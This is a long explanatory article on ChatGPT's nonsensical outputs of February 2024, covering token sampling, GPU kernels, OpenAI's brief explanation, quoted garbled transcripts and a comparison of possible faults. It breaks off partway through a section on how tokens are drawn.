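# ChatGPT's nonsensical outputs of February 2024 and the serving change that caused them

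## How a chatbot's weights become text

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began answering many users in nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported that it produced invented words and unfinished sentences into the next day. OpenAI's notice *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the fault to an optimization that introduced a bug at the step where the model chooses its next word.

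ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while people use the model. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The serving stack is the chain of software and hardware that uses the stored weights to produce the text on a user's screen.

### From text to scores

Before the model processes the user's text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word, part of a word or single character, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That model is newer than those behind ChatGPT in early 2024. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025)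 points out that the same text always gives the same numbers, and that the application turns the model's output numbers back into text at the end. A token's number does not indicate its meaning, so two neighbors in the list can stand for unrelated pieces of text.

The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In gpt-oss-120b, each vector has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers. Every layer has an attention step, which adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Pan and Li use the example of the word "plant", whose starting vector is the same for the noun and the verb. Attention to the surrounding words moves the vector toward the intended sense. Both steps consist mainly of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights.

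After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another weight matrix, which has a row for every entry in the vocabulary. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for each entry. For gpt-oss-120b that means 201,088 logits, and the software soon discards nearly all of them. The lookup table at the start and the matrix at the end each hold 201,088 × 2,880 weights, together about 1.16 billion of the model's 116.8 billion.

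### From scores to the next token

Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. In the version that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, a token *i* with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or the calling program picks.

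Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 5 | 70% | 52% |
| salty | 4 | 26% | 32% |
| thin | 2 | 3.5% | 12% |
| seven | 0 | 0.5% | 4% |

At temperature 1, the four exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 211.4, so "hot" has a probability of 148.4 divided by 211.4, or 70%. At temperature 2, the logits shrink to 2.5, 2, 1 and 0 before the same calculation. The tokens stay in the same order, but "seven", which makes no sense here, becomes about nine times as likely. Lower temperatures favor the top token. At 0.5, "hot" has a probability of 88%, and as *T* approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

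The software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, rather than always taking the most probable one. It does this because methods that search for the most probable continuation can give bland text that gets stuck in loops, as Holtzman and colleagues found even with GPT-2, a strong model for its day. But they also found that sampling from the full list of tokens produced incoherent text, almost unrelated to what came before. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a meaningful share of the probability. If the tail holds only 1% of the probability at each step, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of including at least one token from it.

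Operators therefore shorten the list of tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the soup example, *k* = 2 leaves only "hot" (73%) and "salty" (27%). Some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable continuations and others only one or two, so a fixed *k* can keep too few tokens or too many, while top-p adjusts the number to the context. For the chatbot Claude, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a typical *p* of 0.99 or 0.999. In the soup example, 0.99 would keep "thin" and drop only "seven".

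The order of these operations affects which tokens can be chosen, and the weights don't determine it. *DiFR* (2025) lists a procedure that applies top-k and top-p first and temperature afterwards. With *p* = 0.95, that leaves "hot" and "salty", which together have 96% of the probability at temperature 1. An engine that applied a temperature of 2 first would give those two only 84%, so it would also keep "thin", even though the logits and settings are the same.

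Much serving software never computes the probabilities. According to *DiFR*, most modern inference engines (the programs that run models), including the widely used open-source engine vLLM, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the token with the largest total. At temperature $T$, the total is $z_i + T g_i$, where $z_i$ is the logit and $g_i$ is the random number. This method gives each token exactly the same chance as softmax would, and it suits GPUs better. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a value called the seed, so the same logits, settings, seed and code give the same token.

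The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs all of it through the model again. *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* explains that a 100-token answer usually takes about 100 passes. In a common shortcut, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. From the second pass on, the input includes the tokens chosen in earlier passes, which the model processes in the same way as the user's words.

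| Step | Weights it uses | Ordinary code and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Split text into token numbers | none | tokenizer and its fixed list |
| Look up a vector for each token | embedding matrix | lookup code |
| Run the layers | attention and feed-forward matrices | multiplication code, stored results from earlier tokens |
| Compute the logits | final matrix | multiplication code |
| Apply temperature, top-k and top-p | none | sampling code, settings |
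| Draw a token | none | sampling code, random numbers |
| Turn the number back into text | none | tokenizer and its fixed list |

Every row of the table has an entry in the right-hand column because a file of weights does nothing until a program multiplies by them. Even the middle rows therefore depend on code that engineers can replace without changing the weights. The table also leaves out components that queue requests, share out memory and pass messages between servers, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*.

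### Kernels, and why operators keep rewriting them

Most chatbots run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of small calculations at the same time. The program for one such calculation is called a kernel. *Intro to CUDA C++*, a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows a kernel that adds two lists of 1,024 numbers. The main program launches four blocks of 256 threads, which all run the same few lines of code. Each thread uses its block number and its own number to calculate which position in the lists to add. Thread 10 in block 2 computes 10 + 2 × 256 = 522 and adds the two numbers at that position.

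The length of a list is seldom an exact multiple of the block size. A kernel that gave each of gpt-oss-120b's logits its own thread, in blocks of 256, would need 786 blocks, and 128 threads in the last block would have no logit to work on, so the code needs an explicit check to keep them idle. The calling program sets the number of blocks and threads at each launch, so the same kernel may run in many arrangements.

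Engineers keep rewriting kernels mainly to save money. Evan Morikawa, who led OpenAI's applied engineering group when ChatGPT launched, told Gergely in *Scaling ChatGPT* that Nvidia's H100 chip can do 591 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. Unless the software uses memory efficiently, the expensive part of the chip sits idle. One remedy is batching, which runs many users' requests through the chip together so that it reads the weights once for all of them. Another is fusion, which merges several kernels into one so that intermediate results don't travel out to memory and back. Pan and Li cite a system that used fusion to cut the number of kernel launches per layer by three quarters.

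Picking the token involves no learned numbers and very little mathematics, but it can take long enough to be worth optimizing. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which this step took over 10% of the time per token on a single GPU and 20–38% across several. In the usual design, one kernel writes all the logits to memory and other kernels read them back to choose one token. *FlashSampling* instead chooses the token inside the kernel that computes the logits, which cut the time per token by up to 10% in full runs. *Qrita* (Park, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) speeds up top-k and top-p, which shorten the list of candidate tokens. Engines often sort the entire vocabulary to apply them, although the plausible tokens usually number fewer than 100. *Qrita*'s kernel finds the cut-off without a full sort. It raised throughput by up to 1.4 times and is now vLLM's default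 for this step among kernels written in the GPU language Triton. Both designs aim to leave the output rule unchanged, but they use new code to decide which token comes out.

This work has not slowed since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten and optimized its production kernels, which cut the total cost of serving by 20%, according to *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*. In August 2026, OpenAI said that each new family of models still needs new kernels. For selected parts of its gpt-oss models, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts.

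### One model, many chips, many copies

Large models can also be too big for a single chip. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB and fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, but only because OpenAI stores most of them compressed to 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, they would take up about 234 GB and need three such GPUs, not counting working memory. Morikawa said ChatGPT had hundreds of billions of weights and described machines with eight GPUs each. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more.

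Splitting a model across GPUs changes how the last steps work. Ruiz and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which each GPU holds a slice of the final matrix and computes the logits for its own slice of the vocabulary. With eight GPUs, gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary divides into slices of 25,136 tokens. No single GPU has the logits for the whole vocabulary, so the GPUs must exchange results, and wait for each other, to find the token with the highest logit. The code must also convert each position in a slice to a token number in the full vocabulary. Counting from zero, position 10 on the third GPU is token 50,282, so the code has to add 50,272. With two or four GPUs the slices and offsets are different, and with one GPU neither step is needed.

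A single copy of the model, however many chips it runs on, cannot serve a large user base. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, and OpenAI could not order more of one standard machine because none were available. Morikawa's team used GPUs wherever its cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, had them, and was soon running clusters in many regions of the world. The fleet is the set of all copies serving users at one time.

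Chatbot operators tend to end up with a mix of hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and says that each kind needs its own optimizations, though it aims for the same quality on all of them. OpenAI's hardware has grown more varied since the incident. It added Cerebras chips to its production serving stack in February 2026, and in June it presented its own inference chip, Jalapeño, built with Broadcom. Even on GPUs of one make, copies of the model can differ in the type and number of chips they use, how the model is spread over those chips, and their settings, which together make up a GPU configuration. A kernel may have to work in all of these configurations, or the operator may keep different kernels for different ones.

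Load-balancing software sends each request to a copy of the model with spare capacity, and users can't choose which one. Two people who ask the same question in the same minute may therefore get answers computed with identical weights but different kernels on different chips.

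## What users saw and what OpenAI reported

OpenAI reports outages and other faults on a public status page, where its notice about ChatGPT's nonsense has five entries. The page now shows their times without a time zone, but they are consistent with UTC. On the day of the incident, a user copied the second entry into *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, with the stamp 15:47 PST. The status page now lists that entry at 11:47 PM, eight hours later, which matches the difference between PST and UTC. The Pacific times for the first three entries in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes ‘off the rails’ with gibberish answers* (2024) also agree.

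| Entry | UTC | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating reports of "unexpected responses" | 20 February, 23:40 | 20 February, 3:40 p.m. |
| Issue identified | 20 February, 23:47 | 20 February, 3:47 p.m. |
| Monitoring | 21 February, 00:59 | 20 February, 4:59 p.m. |
| Operating normally | 21 February, 07:14 (doubtful) | 20 February, 11:14 p.m. |
| Explanation posted | 22 February, 01:02 | 21 February, 5:02 p.m. |

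The first two entries are only seven minutes apart. OpenAI's engineers may have been working on the problem for some time before the company posted anything, or they may have had a recent change to suspect. The monitoring entry came 72 minutes after the second. Companies usually post that status once a fix is in place, so OpenAI probably deployed the fix between 23:47 and 00:59, though it gives no time for it.

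The fourth entry's time, 07:14 UTC, conflicts with press reports. If it is right, OpenAI declared the incident resolved 7 hours and 34 minutes after its first notice. But Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* put the resolution at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, which is 16:14 UTC, or 16 hours and 34 minutes after the first notice. The news agency AFP, in a story Mail & Guardian ran as *‘Haunted’ ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), also reported that more than 16 hours passed before OpenAI posted that ChatGPT was operating normally.

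The later time is more likely. 404 Media still found the monitoring message on the status page when it tried ChatGPT on Wednesday morning, and 07:14 UTC was only 2:14 a.m. in New York. *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024), which The Independent time-stamped 16:56 GMT, also gave the monitoring message as the latest update. Griffin may have written that line a little earlier, but is unlikely to have written it nine hours earlier.

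Why the page shows 07:14 is unclear. That time is 11:14 p.m. in San Francisco, so both versions are 11:14 in some American time zone, and someone may have confused morning with evening or one time zone with another. Gizmodo could have made that mistake instead, but that would leave AFP's count and the two reports of a page still on "monitoring" unexplained.

Neither figure measures how long the nonsense lasted. 404 Media and Gizmodo saw nothing wrong when they tried ChatGPT on Wednesday morning, hours before the later resolution time. But Gizmodo noted that complaints were still coming in early that morning, and an early version of its story in Quartz said the trouble appeared to be continuing. Some of those complaints may have been about answers from the evening before.

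It is just as unclear when the problem started. OpenAI was already responding to users' reports in its first notice, at 23:40, and it dates the optimization to 20 February without giving an hour. If it meant the date in California, the change went live at most 15 hours and 40 minutes before that notice. VentureBeat reported that the nonsense started on Tuesday afternoon. Ars Technica wrote that it asked OpenAI for comment on Tuesday morning, which would put the first bad answers at least six hours before the notice, but it probably meant Wednesday, because a spokesperson replied by pointing to the status page, which had no entry about the problem on Tuesday morning.

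### The transcripts

Users posted most of the evidence as screenshots on Reddit and X. The symptoms overlap, and a single answer could show several of them.

Many answers began normally and then became nonsensical. The fullest example is in the forum thread, where a user asked GPT-4 whether sheer curtains could go on top of blackout curtains. The first two paragraphs, about 120 words, answer the question sensibly. In the third, curtains become an element of "window topography". The fifth includes the phrase "complement the frictions or advance the prerogative", and after that the sentences shrink to fragments such as "A roll in wonder and command on ship." The user then asked where the answer had gone wrong. The next reply also began in fairly plausible English, became nonsensical in the same way, and ended with a long string of offers to help.

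Other users described the same pattern. Ars Technica quoted one on Reddit who wrote that answers "begin coherently, like normal, then devolve into nonsense". *Why ChatGPT answered queries in gibberish on Tuesday* (2024) reports a reply to the question "What is a computer?" that ran for a few slightly odd paragraphs before it reached "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science". Starting a new conversation did not always help. Another user in the forum thread tried it, and within four prompts ChatGPT was listing random pairs of words, though a later conversation was normal.

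Some replies mixed languages. Sean McGuire, who works at the architecture firm Gensler, shared screenshots of replies that blended Spanish and English. According to The Daily Dot's *‘Reading this at 2am is scary’*, the chatbot apologized when the user asked whether it was having a stroke, writing that "the cogs en la tecla might get a bit whimsical" (*tecla* is Spanish for a key on a keyboard). It also promised to be as clear "como l'eau", which is half Spanish and half French. Cawley (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT Is Acting Weird and No One Knows Why* that nobody had prompted the Spanglish. Griffin also mentioned Latin.

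Later in the same conversation, ChatGPT produced words that don't exist, as in "Let me encycloplease me si there's more wonderenda" (The Washington Times, 2024). A model's vocabulary includes parts of words, so the model can build invented words from ordinary tokens. Here the start of "encyclopedia" runs into "please". An invented word therefore doesn't show that the tokenizer or its vocabulary was damaged.

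ChatGPT also repeated phrases. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reported that a user who had been talking about jazz albums got "Happy listening!" with a musical-note emoji more than a dozen times. The repetition came with the fragments "Love piece. Time-lapse. The bookend. Drift and milk," which Roach quoted in *ChatGPT shortly devolved into an AI mess*. Another user repeatedly got "— and it is", according to Fast Company's *ChatGPT is behaving weirdly (and you’re probably reading too much into it)*.

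The oddest symptom was a drift into archaic or literary prose. A recipe for sun-dried tomatoes contained the instruction "Forsake the new fruition morsel in your beloved cookery". A user who asked for a comparison of two hiking backpacks got a "green-gilded high book way of state and yearn". In The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours*, one user complained of "Shakespearean style rants", and another asked for a one-sentence summary of a paragraph and got something like a Victorian epic.

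Much of this nonsense is close to grammatical. Even a passage 404 Media quoted that has no discernible meaning puts nouns and prepositions roughly where they would go in an English sentence: "The 12th to the degree and the pool to the land". A reader of Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) compared the effect to Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which people speak fluently but make little sense. The comparison is fair, though it applies only to the surface of the text. If the software had been drawing tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, it would have produced a jumble of unrelated word parts.

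Articles about the outputs far outnumber the examples because they repeat the same jazz, computer, tomato and Spanglish conversations. Ten reports of "Happy listening!" are therefore evidence of only one user's conversation. TweakTown's *ChatGPT loses its marbles, talks gibberish, and worries one user* warned that fake transcripts were also circulating, including a passage lifted from the story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*.

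Journalists also copied the outputs carelessly. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) has "clicklies to grape-turn-tooth" where Popular Science has "clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". The Daily Dot's version of the Spanglish apology has "cam" and "gracis", while Cawley's has "came" and "gracias". Those misspellings might come from the fault or from a journalist's typing, so anyone trying to infer the bug from individual letters would need the original screenshots.

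Paraphrasing an output could distort it more than a typing error would. A user who asked for help with JavaScript code got a long, rambling reply that included the words "Let’s keep the line as if AI in the room". TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it’s being even creepier than usual* reported that the chatbot had claimed to be in the room with the user, though the words aren't a claim of any kind.

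A more serious limitation is that people post the funniest and most alarming answers. If the fault also produced readable answers with a wrong figure or a slightly wrong word, few users would have noticed, and fewer would have shared a screenshot. The curtain answer contained subtle errors like these before it became obvious nonsense. None of the journalists who tried ChatGPT afterwards reproduced the fault, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how common the milder errors were.

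### Who got the nonsense

Users and reporters who named a model usually named GPT-4, which paying subscribers could choose in ChatGPT. Bathgate, in *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*, wrote that the problem appeared to be specific to GPT-4, and Roach and The Daily Dot thought so too. TechRadar tried the free version, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, only after the problem had ended, and left open whether it had been faulty. GPT-4 may appear more often in the reports simply because paying subscribers were more likely to complain or to mention which model they were using.

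One post on X reported the problem in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. Language Log reproduced the post and Gizmodo relied on it, so this too is a single user's report. OpenAI's notice names only ChatGPT and doesn't mention the API, which other companies' programs use to call the models. AFP described the forum users as developers, but the conversations in their thread took place in ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the API was affected.

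OpenAI did not say how many users or answers were affected. The Daily Beast wrote that the issue seemed to persist for the majority of users, but cited no source. *Why ChatGPT answered queries in gibberish on Tuesday* goes further, saying that "many, if not all" users were affected, but Roach noted that some people were using ChatGPT without trouble. The number of screenshots posted doesn't settle the question, because a small share of users could have produced them. If a tenth of ChatGPT's about 100 million weekly users had used it that evening and 1% of those had encountered the fault, 100,000 people would have seen nonsense, more than enough to account for the screenshots on Reddit.

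OpenAI said the wrong results came from certain GPU configurations, so copies of the model in other configurations should have worked properly throughout. This suggests that not all traffic was affected, but the faulty configurations could have been handling a small share of it or most of it.

### OpenAI's explanation, sentence by sentence

The explanation, seven sentences and 107 words long, appeared about 25 hours after the first notice. When AFP, Ars Technica and Popular Science asked for comment, OpenAI referred them to its status page, so reporters had little other information.

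OpenAI's opening sentence attributes the bug to "an optimization to the user experience" on 20 February. OpenAI doesn't say what it was trying to improve. A speed-up is the natural reading, since an optimization in engineering usually makes something faster or cheaper and the fault turned out to be in kernels, but the phrase could also cover a change to how answers read. The same sentence describes a bug in how the model "processes language", which is too broad to show where the fault was.

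OpenAI explains that language models respond by "randomly sampling words based in part on probabilities", and that their language consists of numbers that correspond to tokens. This is the ordinary process of drawing a token and looking up its text. OpenAI presumably wrote "in part" to allow for settings such as temperature and top-p, but it doesn't elaborate.

OpenAI then located the bug in "the step where the model chooses these numbers". "These numbers" can only be the token numbers mentioned in OpenAI's previous sentence, so the step is the choice of the next token. Gizmodo paraphrased it as the step where the model chooses probabilities, which moves the fault to an earlier part of the calculation. *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the software had picked the wrong tokens or had picked the right ones and then turned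 them into the wrong words. OpenAI's description of the step favors the first explanation, but the phrase "lost in translation" in its next sentence suggests the second.

The next sentence, in which OpenAI wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", is the hardest to interpret. "Slightly wrong" makes more sense if it describes the scores or probabilities behind the choice, or tokens that were merely less suitable than the right ones. Read literally, it would mean token numbers that were off by a little, such as 5,001 in place of 5,000. Neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated pieces of text, so a steady shift of that kind would be hard to reconcile with the near-grammatical transcripts. OpenAI was writing for a general audience and may not have meant "slightly" precisely.

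The sixth sentence, which begins "More technically", contains nearly all the engineering information: "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations." The plural "kernels" could mean several different kernels or many launches of one. "Incorrect results" means the calculation finished and returned something, so the error was silent. "In certain GPU configurations" means the same code gave right answers elsewhere, and the failure was probably systematic, recurring wherever those configurations were used. This sentence is in some tension with the earlier one about choosing numbers, because "inference kernels" could refer to any kernel that runs the model, including the ones that multiply by the weights. If those had failed, the software could have chosen correctly from wrong logits. The simplest way to reconcile the two sentences is to assume the faulty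 kernels were the ones that pick the token, but OpenAI doesn't say that they were.

OpenAI wrote in the last sentence that it "rolled out a fix" after identifying the cause. It could have corrected the kernels, switched off the optimization, or moved traffic away from the faulty configurations. *Why ChatGPT answered queries in gibberish on Tuesday* suggests that OpenAI returned to an earlier release. The repair apparently took little more than an hour, which is consistent with that explanation, but the other fixes are also possible in that time.

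OpenAI did not mention the model's weights in its explanation, but there is strong reason to infer that they stayed the same. Wrong results that appear only in certain GPU configurations point to the code that runs the model, because bad weights would give bad answers on any arrangement of chips. OpenAI also did not mention retraining or a new model.

Much else is missing:

- the optimization itself and its purpose
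- the kernels at fault and the calculation they got wrong
- the type, number and arrangement of the GPUs
- the models concerned, and whether programs outside ChatGPT were calling them
- the hour at which the change went live, and the share of traffic that reached it
- the tests OpenAI ran beforehand, and why they missed the fault
- any change to its testing or release process afterwards

OpenAI has published some of these details about other incidents. In a write-up of an outage on 17 June 2024, OpenAI (2024) gave the start and end times to the minute, stated that most requests were failing at one point, and listed three separate issues, one of them in the inference engine. After some ChatGPT users got a blank screen one September night, OpenAI traced the problem to misconfigured rules for blocking attacks on its servers. It estimated that up to 20% of page loads had failed and reported that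 it had since improved its detection and monitoring.

Those failures were easier to count because a server's logs record a failed request as an error, while a page of nonsense is logged as a completed answer. OpenAI may not have known how many bad answers it had sent. That would excuse it for not reporting the share of traffic affected, but not for omitting the rest of the list, since its engineers must have known which kernels they repaired and on which machines.

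The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI systems, covers the incident in entry 642, *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* (2024). The entry gathers five news reports and names ChatGPT's users as the people harmed, but it adds nothing about the cause. An automatic classifier filed the incident under "lack of capability or robustness" and listed "AI" as the entity responsible. OpenAI's account fits neither label well. By that account, the model had not become less capable, and a change the company made to its own software caused the problem.

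### The early guesses

For about a day, users and reporters had no official explanation, and they offered many of their own. The most common one in the press was that OpenAI had set the temperature too high, which Griffin, Popular Science, TechRadar, Ars Technica and Bathgate all repeated. Bathgate explained that OpenAI allows values from 0 to 2 and quoted a user who found anything above 1.5 "almost completely unstable".

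It was a reasonable guess, since a high temperature does make unsuitable words more likely. But OpenAI's explanation is evidence against somebody having picked a bad value, because correct kernels would have applied that value in the same way on every GPU configuration. A kernel that applied the temperature wrongly would still be consistent with OpenAI's explanation. The loops are hard to explain in either case, because a higher temperature ordinarily makes a phrase less likely to repeat a dozen times in a row.

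Ars Technica listed three more possible explanations, one of which was that ChatGPT had suddenly lost the earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI attributed the fault to something else, and the forum transcript is also evidence against this explanation. When the user asked where the curtain answer had gone wrong, the garbled reply quoted the phrase "bespoke part of your room decor" word for word from the first answer, so the model still had the earlier text in at least that conversation.

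Another theory was that OpenAI was testing a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the paid service. OpenAI might have released one at about the same time, but it attributed the problem to an optimization and the kernels. The third theory was a bug in ChatGPT's new memory feature, which carried details over from one conversation to the next. Most users didn't have that feature yet. It would also have added text to the input before the model chose any tokens, and the bug was in the step where the model chose them.

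Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, ran a poll on X about the cause. Entrepreneur reported that most respondents picked "corrupted weights", while others suspected a hack or faulty hardware. OpenAI blamed the calculation instead. Corrupted weights could also make a model suddenly stop making sense, but they would affect every copy that loaded them, whatever chips it ran on. The hardware guess was partly right because the fault depended on the GPUs, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any chip was broken, and the account doesn't mention an attack.

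Cawley suspected that ChatGPT had absorbed too much from its users, and quoted James Zou, a Stanford researcher, on models that change as feedback comes in. OpenAI does use feedback to train later versions, but a conversation doesn't change the weights of the model answering, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve training.

Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face made the best guess about the cause. She told Fast Company that an update to some component of ChatGPT had probably led it to produce gibberish "under some conditions". OpenAI reported a similar explanation that evening.

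OpenAI's explanation prompted new guesses, this time about the kernels. In the comments on Language Log, one reader took it to mean that OpenAI had run its calculations with too little precision. Another thought the software might have rounded many very small probabilities down to zero. A third passed on a theory that the code had always divided by the wrong quantity, without harm until OpenAI changed the number of GPUs. OpenAI's wording is vague enough to fit all three, and the company has not confirmed any.

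## What kind of fault could produce such text

OpenAI has not named the calculation that failed, so any answer is an inference from the wording of its notice, the transcripts and how serving software usually works. OpenAI wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", and four kinds of fault could fit that phrase. The kernels may have computed wrong logits, removed the wrong tokens from a list of candidates based on good logits, drawn badly from a good list, or picked the right token and passed on the wrong number for it. These faults would affect the text differently, so the transcripts can help to tell them apart.

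### Wrong logits

The mildest fault in logits is rounding error, which occurs because chips store numbers with limited precision. In bf16, the 16-bit format in which Anthropic computes Claude's next-token probabilities, the values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding moves a number in that range by at most 0.0625. In the soup example, the logits of "hot", "salty", "thin" and "seven" were 5, 4, 2 and 0. Adding 20 to each puts them between 16 and 32 without changing the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If rounding then lowered "hot" and raised "seven" by the maximum amount, the probability of "seven" would go from 0.47% to 0.53%, a change nobody would notice.

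The Language Log reader who blamed too little precision would be right only if the rounding were much coarser than this, or if the errors grew as they passed through dozens of layers. Another reader suspected that tiny probabilities were being rounded down to zero. This does happen in float16, another common format, to values below about 3 in 100 million. But even if all 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary were just under that limit, together they would hold only 0.6% of the probability. Losing them would also remove the least suitable tokens, which top-p does on purpose.

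Mistakes in combining the work of several GPUs can be far larger. When engineers split a matrix across GPUs, each GPU may compute only part of every sum, and the software then adds the parts. If it missed one part or counted it twice, every later number would be off. The theory about dividing by the wrong quantity, which a third reader passed on, describes a mistake of this type and works in theory. Suppose a kernel averages the parts when it should add them, and another line of code doubles the result because the original machines had two GPUs. The mistakes cancel on two GPUs, but on four, every logit comes out at half its proper size. This is equivalent to a temperature of 2 and raises the probability of "seven" from 0.5% to 4%. On eight GPUs, the equivalent temperature is 4, and the probability of "seven" reaches 11%.

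A fault like this would look from the outside like a higher temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of high temperatures on open-weight models. With temperature applied before top-p, as in most engines, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by a top-p of 0.9 from 2 to about 90,000. The models wrote word salad from the first paragraph. A temperature of 2 halves the logits. Many of ChatGPT's bad answers began well, so a fault that halved the logits throughout a reply would be too strong to explain them.

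A weaker distortion fits better. With top-k sampling at a temperature of 1.5, quality scores from another model fell from 3.2 to 1.5 out of 10 over the course of a long story. But those stories ran to 16,000 tokens, and the curtain answer became incoherent within a few hundred.

Wrong logits don't have to produce gibberish. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in how vLLM handled attention that affected the model Gemma 3. Asked for the price of a sandwich order, the model correctly worked out $15, $3 and $2 for the items, then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45, all in perfect grammar. A fault in the layers could therefore damage a model's use of earlier text while leaving its sentences fluent. The early stage of the curtain answer is similar, with "window topography" appearing in otherwise normal prose.

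### A filter that keeps the wrong tokens

A faulty top-k or top-p filter could throw out good tokens or let in bad ones, and the two errors have quite different effects.

If the filter loses the most likely token, as Anthropic's did at certain batch sizes in 2025, "hot" disappears from the soup example. The exponentials of the other three tokens, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, add up to 63.0, so "salty" rises from 26% to 87%, "thin" gets 12% and "seven" 1.6%. "The soup was too salty" is a good sentence, but the next sentence has to follow from the soup being salty instead of hot. A reply with many such substitutions would still be word-like and fairly grammatical, but it would drift away from the question and be full of words that are nearly right. "Forsake the new fruition morsel in your beloved cookery", from the recipe for sun-dried tomatoes, reads as if the model had repeatedly picked its third choice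 of word.

The damage is worse where only one continuation makes sense. After "encyclo", a model might give the ending "pedia" 99.9% of the probability and spread the last 0.1% over thousands of other tokens. If the filter drops "pedia", the software multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1,000, so a token that had 0.02% now has 20%. This could have produced ChatGPT's "encycloplease".

Mixed languages would also fit a sampling fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* treats slips into another language as a side effect of sampling. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, had a token from a different language among its candidates. That token was the model's top choice 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. When a token in the right language ranks only slightly ahead,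 a filter that removes it can switch the language, and the new word then makes more of that language likely. OpenAI's coding tool Codex later gave answers that switched language mid-sentence, which Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, attributed to a bug in constrained sampling, a method that limits which tokens the model may choose.

It is less clear that letting in bad tokens would have been enough. Holtzman and colleagues got incoherent text when they sampled from the full list of tokens, but they used GPT-2. In one test by Roush and colleagues, a much newer model working as a programming agent at a temperature of 1 solved 46% of the tasks both with top-p and with no filter. GPT-4 was far stronger than GPT-2, so losing the filter would probably have caused only an occasional stray token, unless the temperature was also high.

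*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such strays in a small reasoning model, which sometimes produced a random token, such as a rare foreign character, in the middle of sensible reasoning. At those points, the three most likely tokens typically held about 70% of the probability, and the rest was spread over a long tail. In the worst test version, 19.9% of responses contained a suspected stray, and a filter that removed only extremely unlikely tokens cut this to 0.1%. The text after a stray mostly continued normally. ChatGPT's transcripts, by contrast, contain few foreign characters and have whole paragraphs that never become coherent again.

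### A bad draw

Software can draw a token by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. In the soup example, "hot" covers 0 to 0.702, "salty" continues to 0.960, "thin" to 0.995 and "seven" to 1. The software then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.80 gives "salty".

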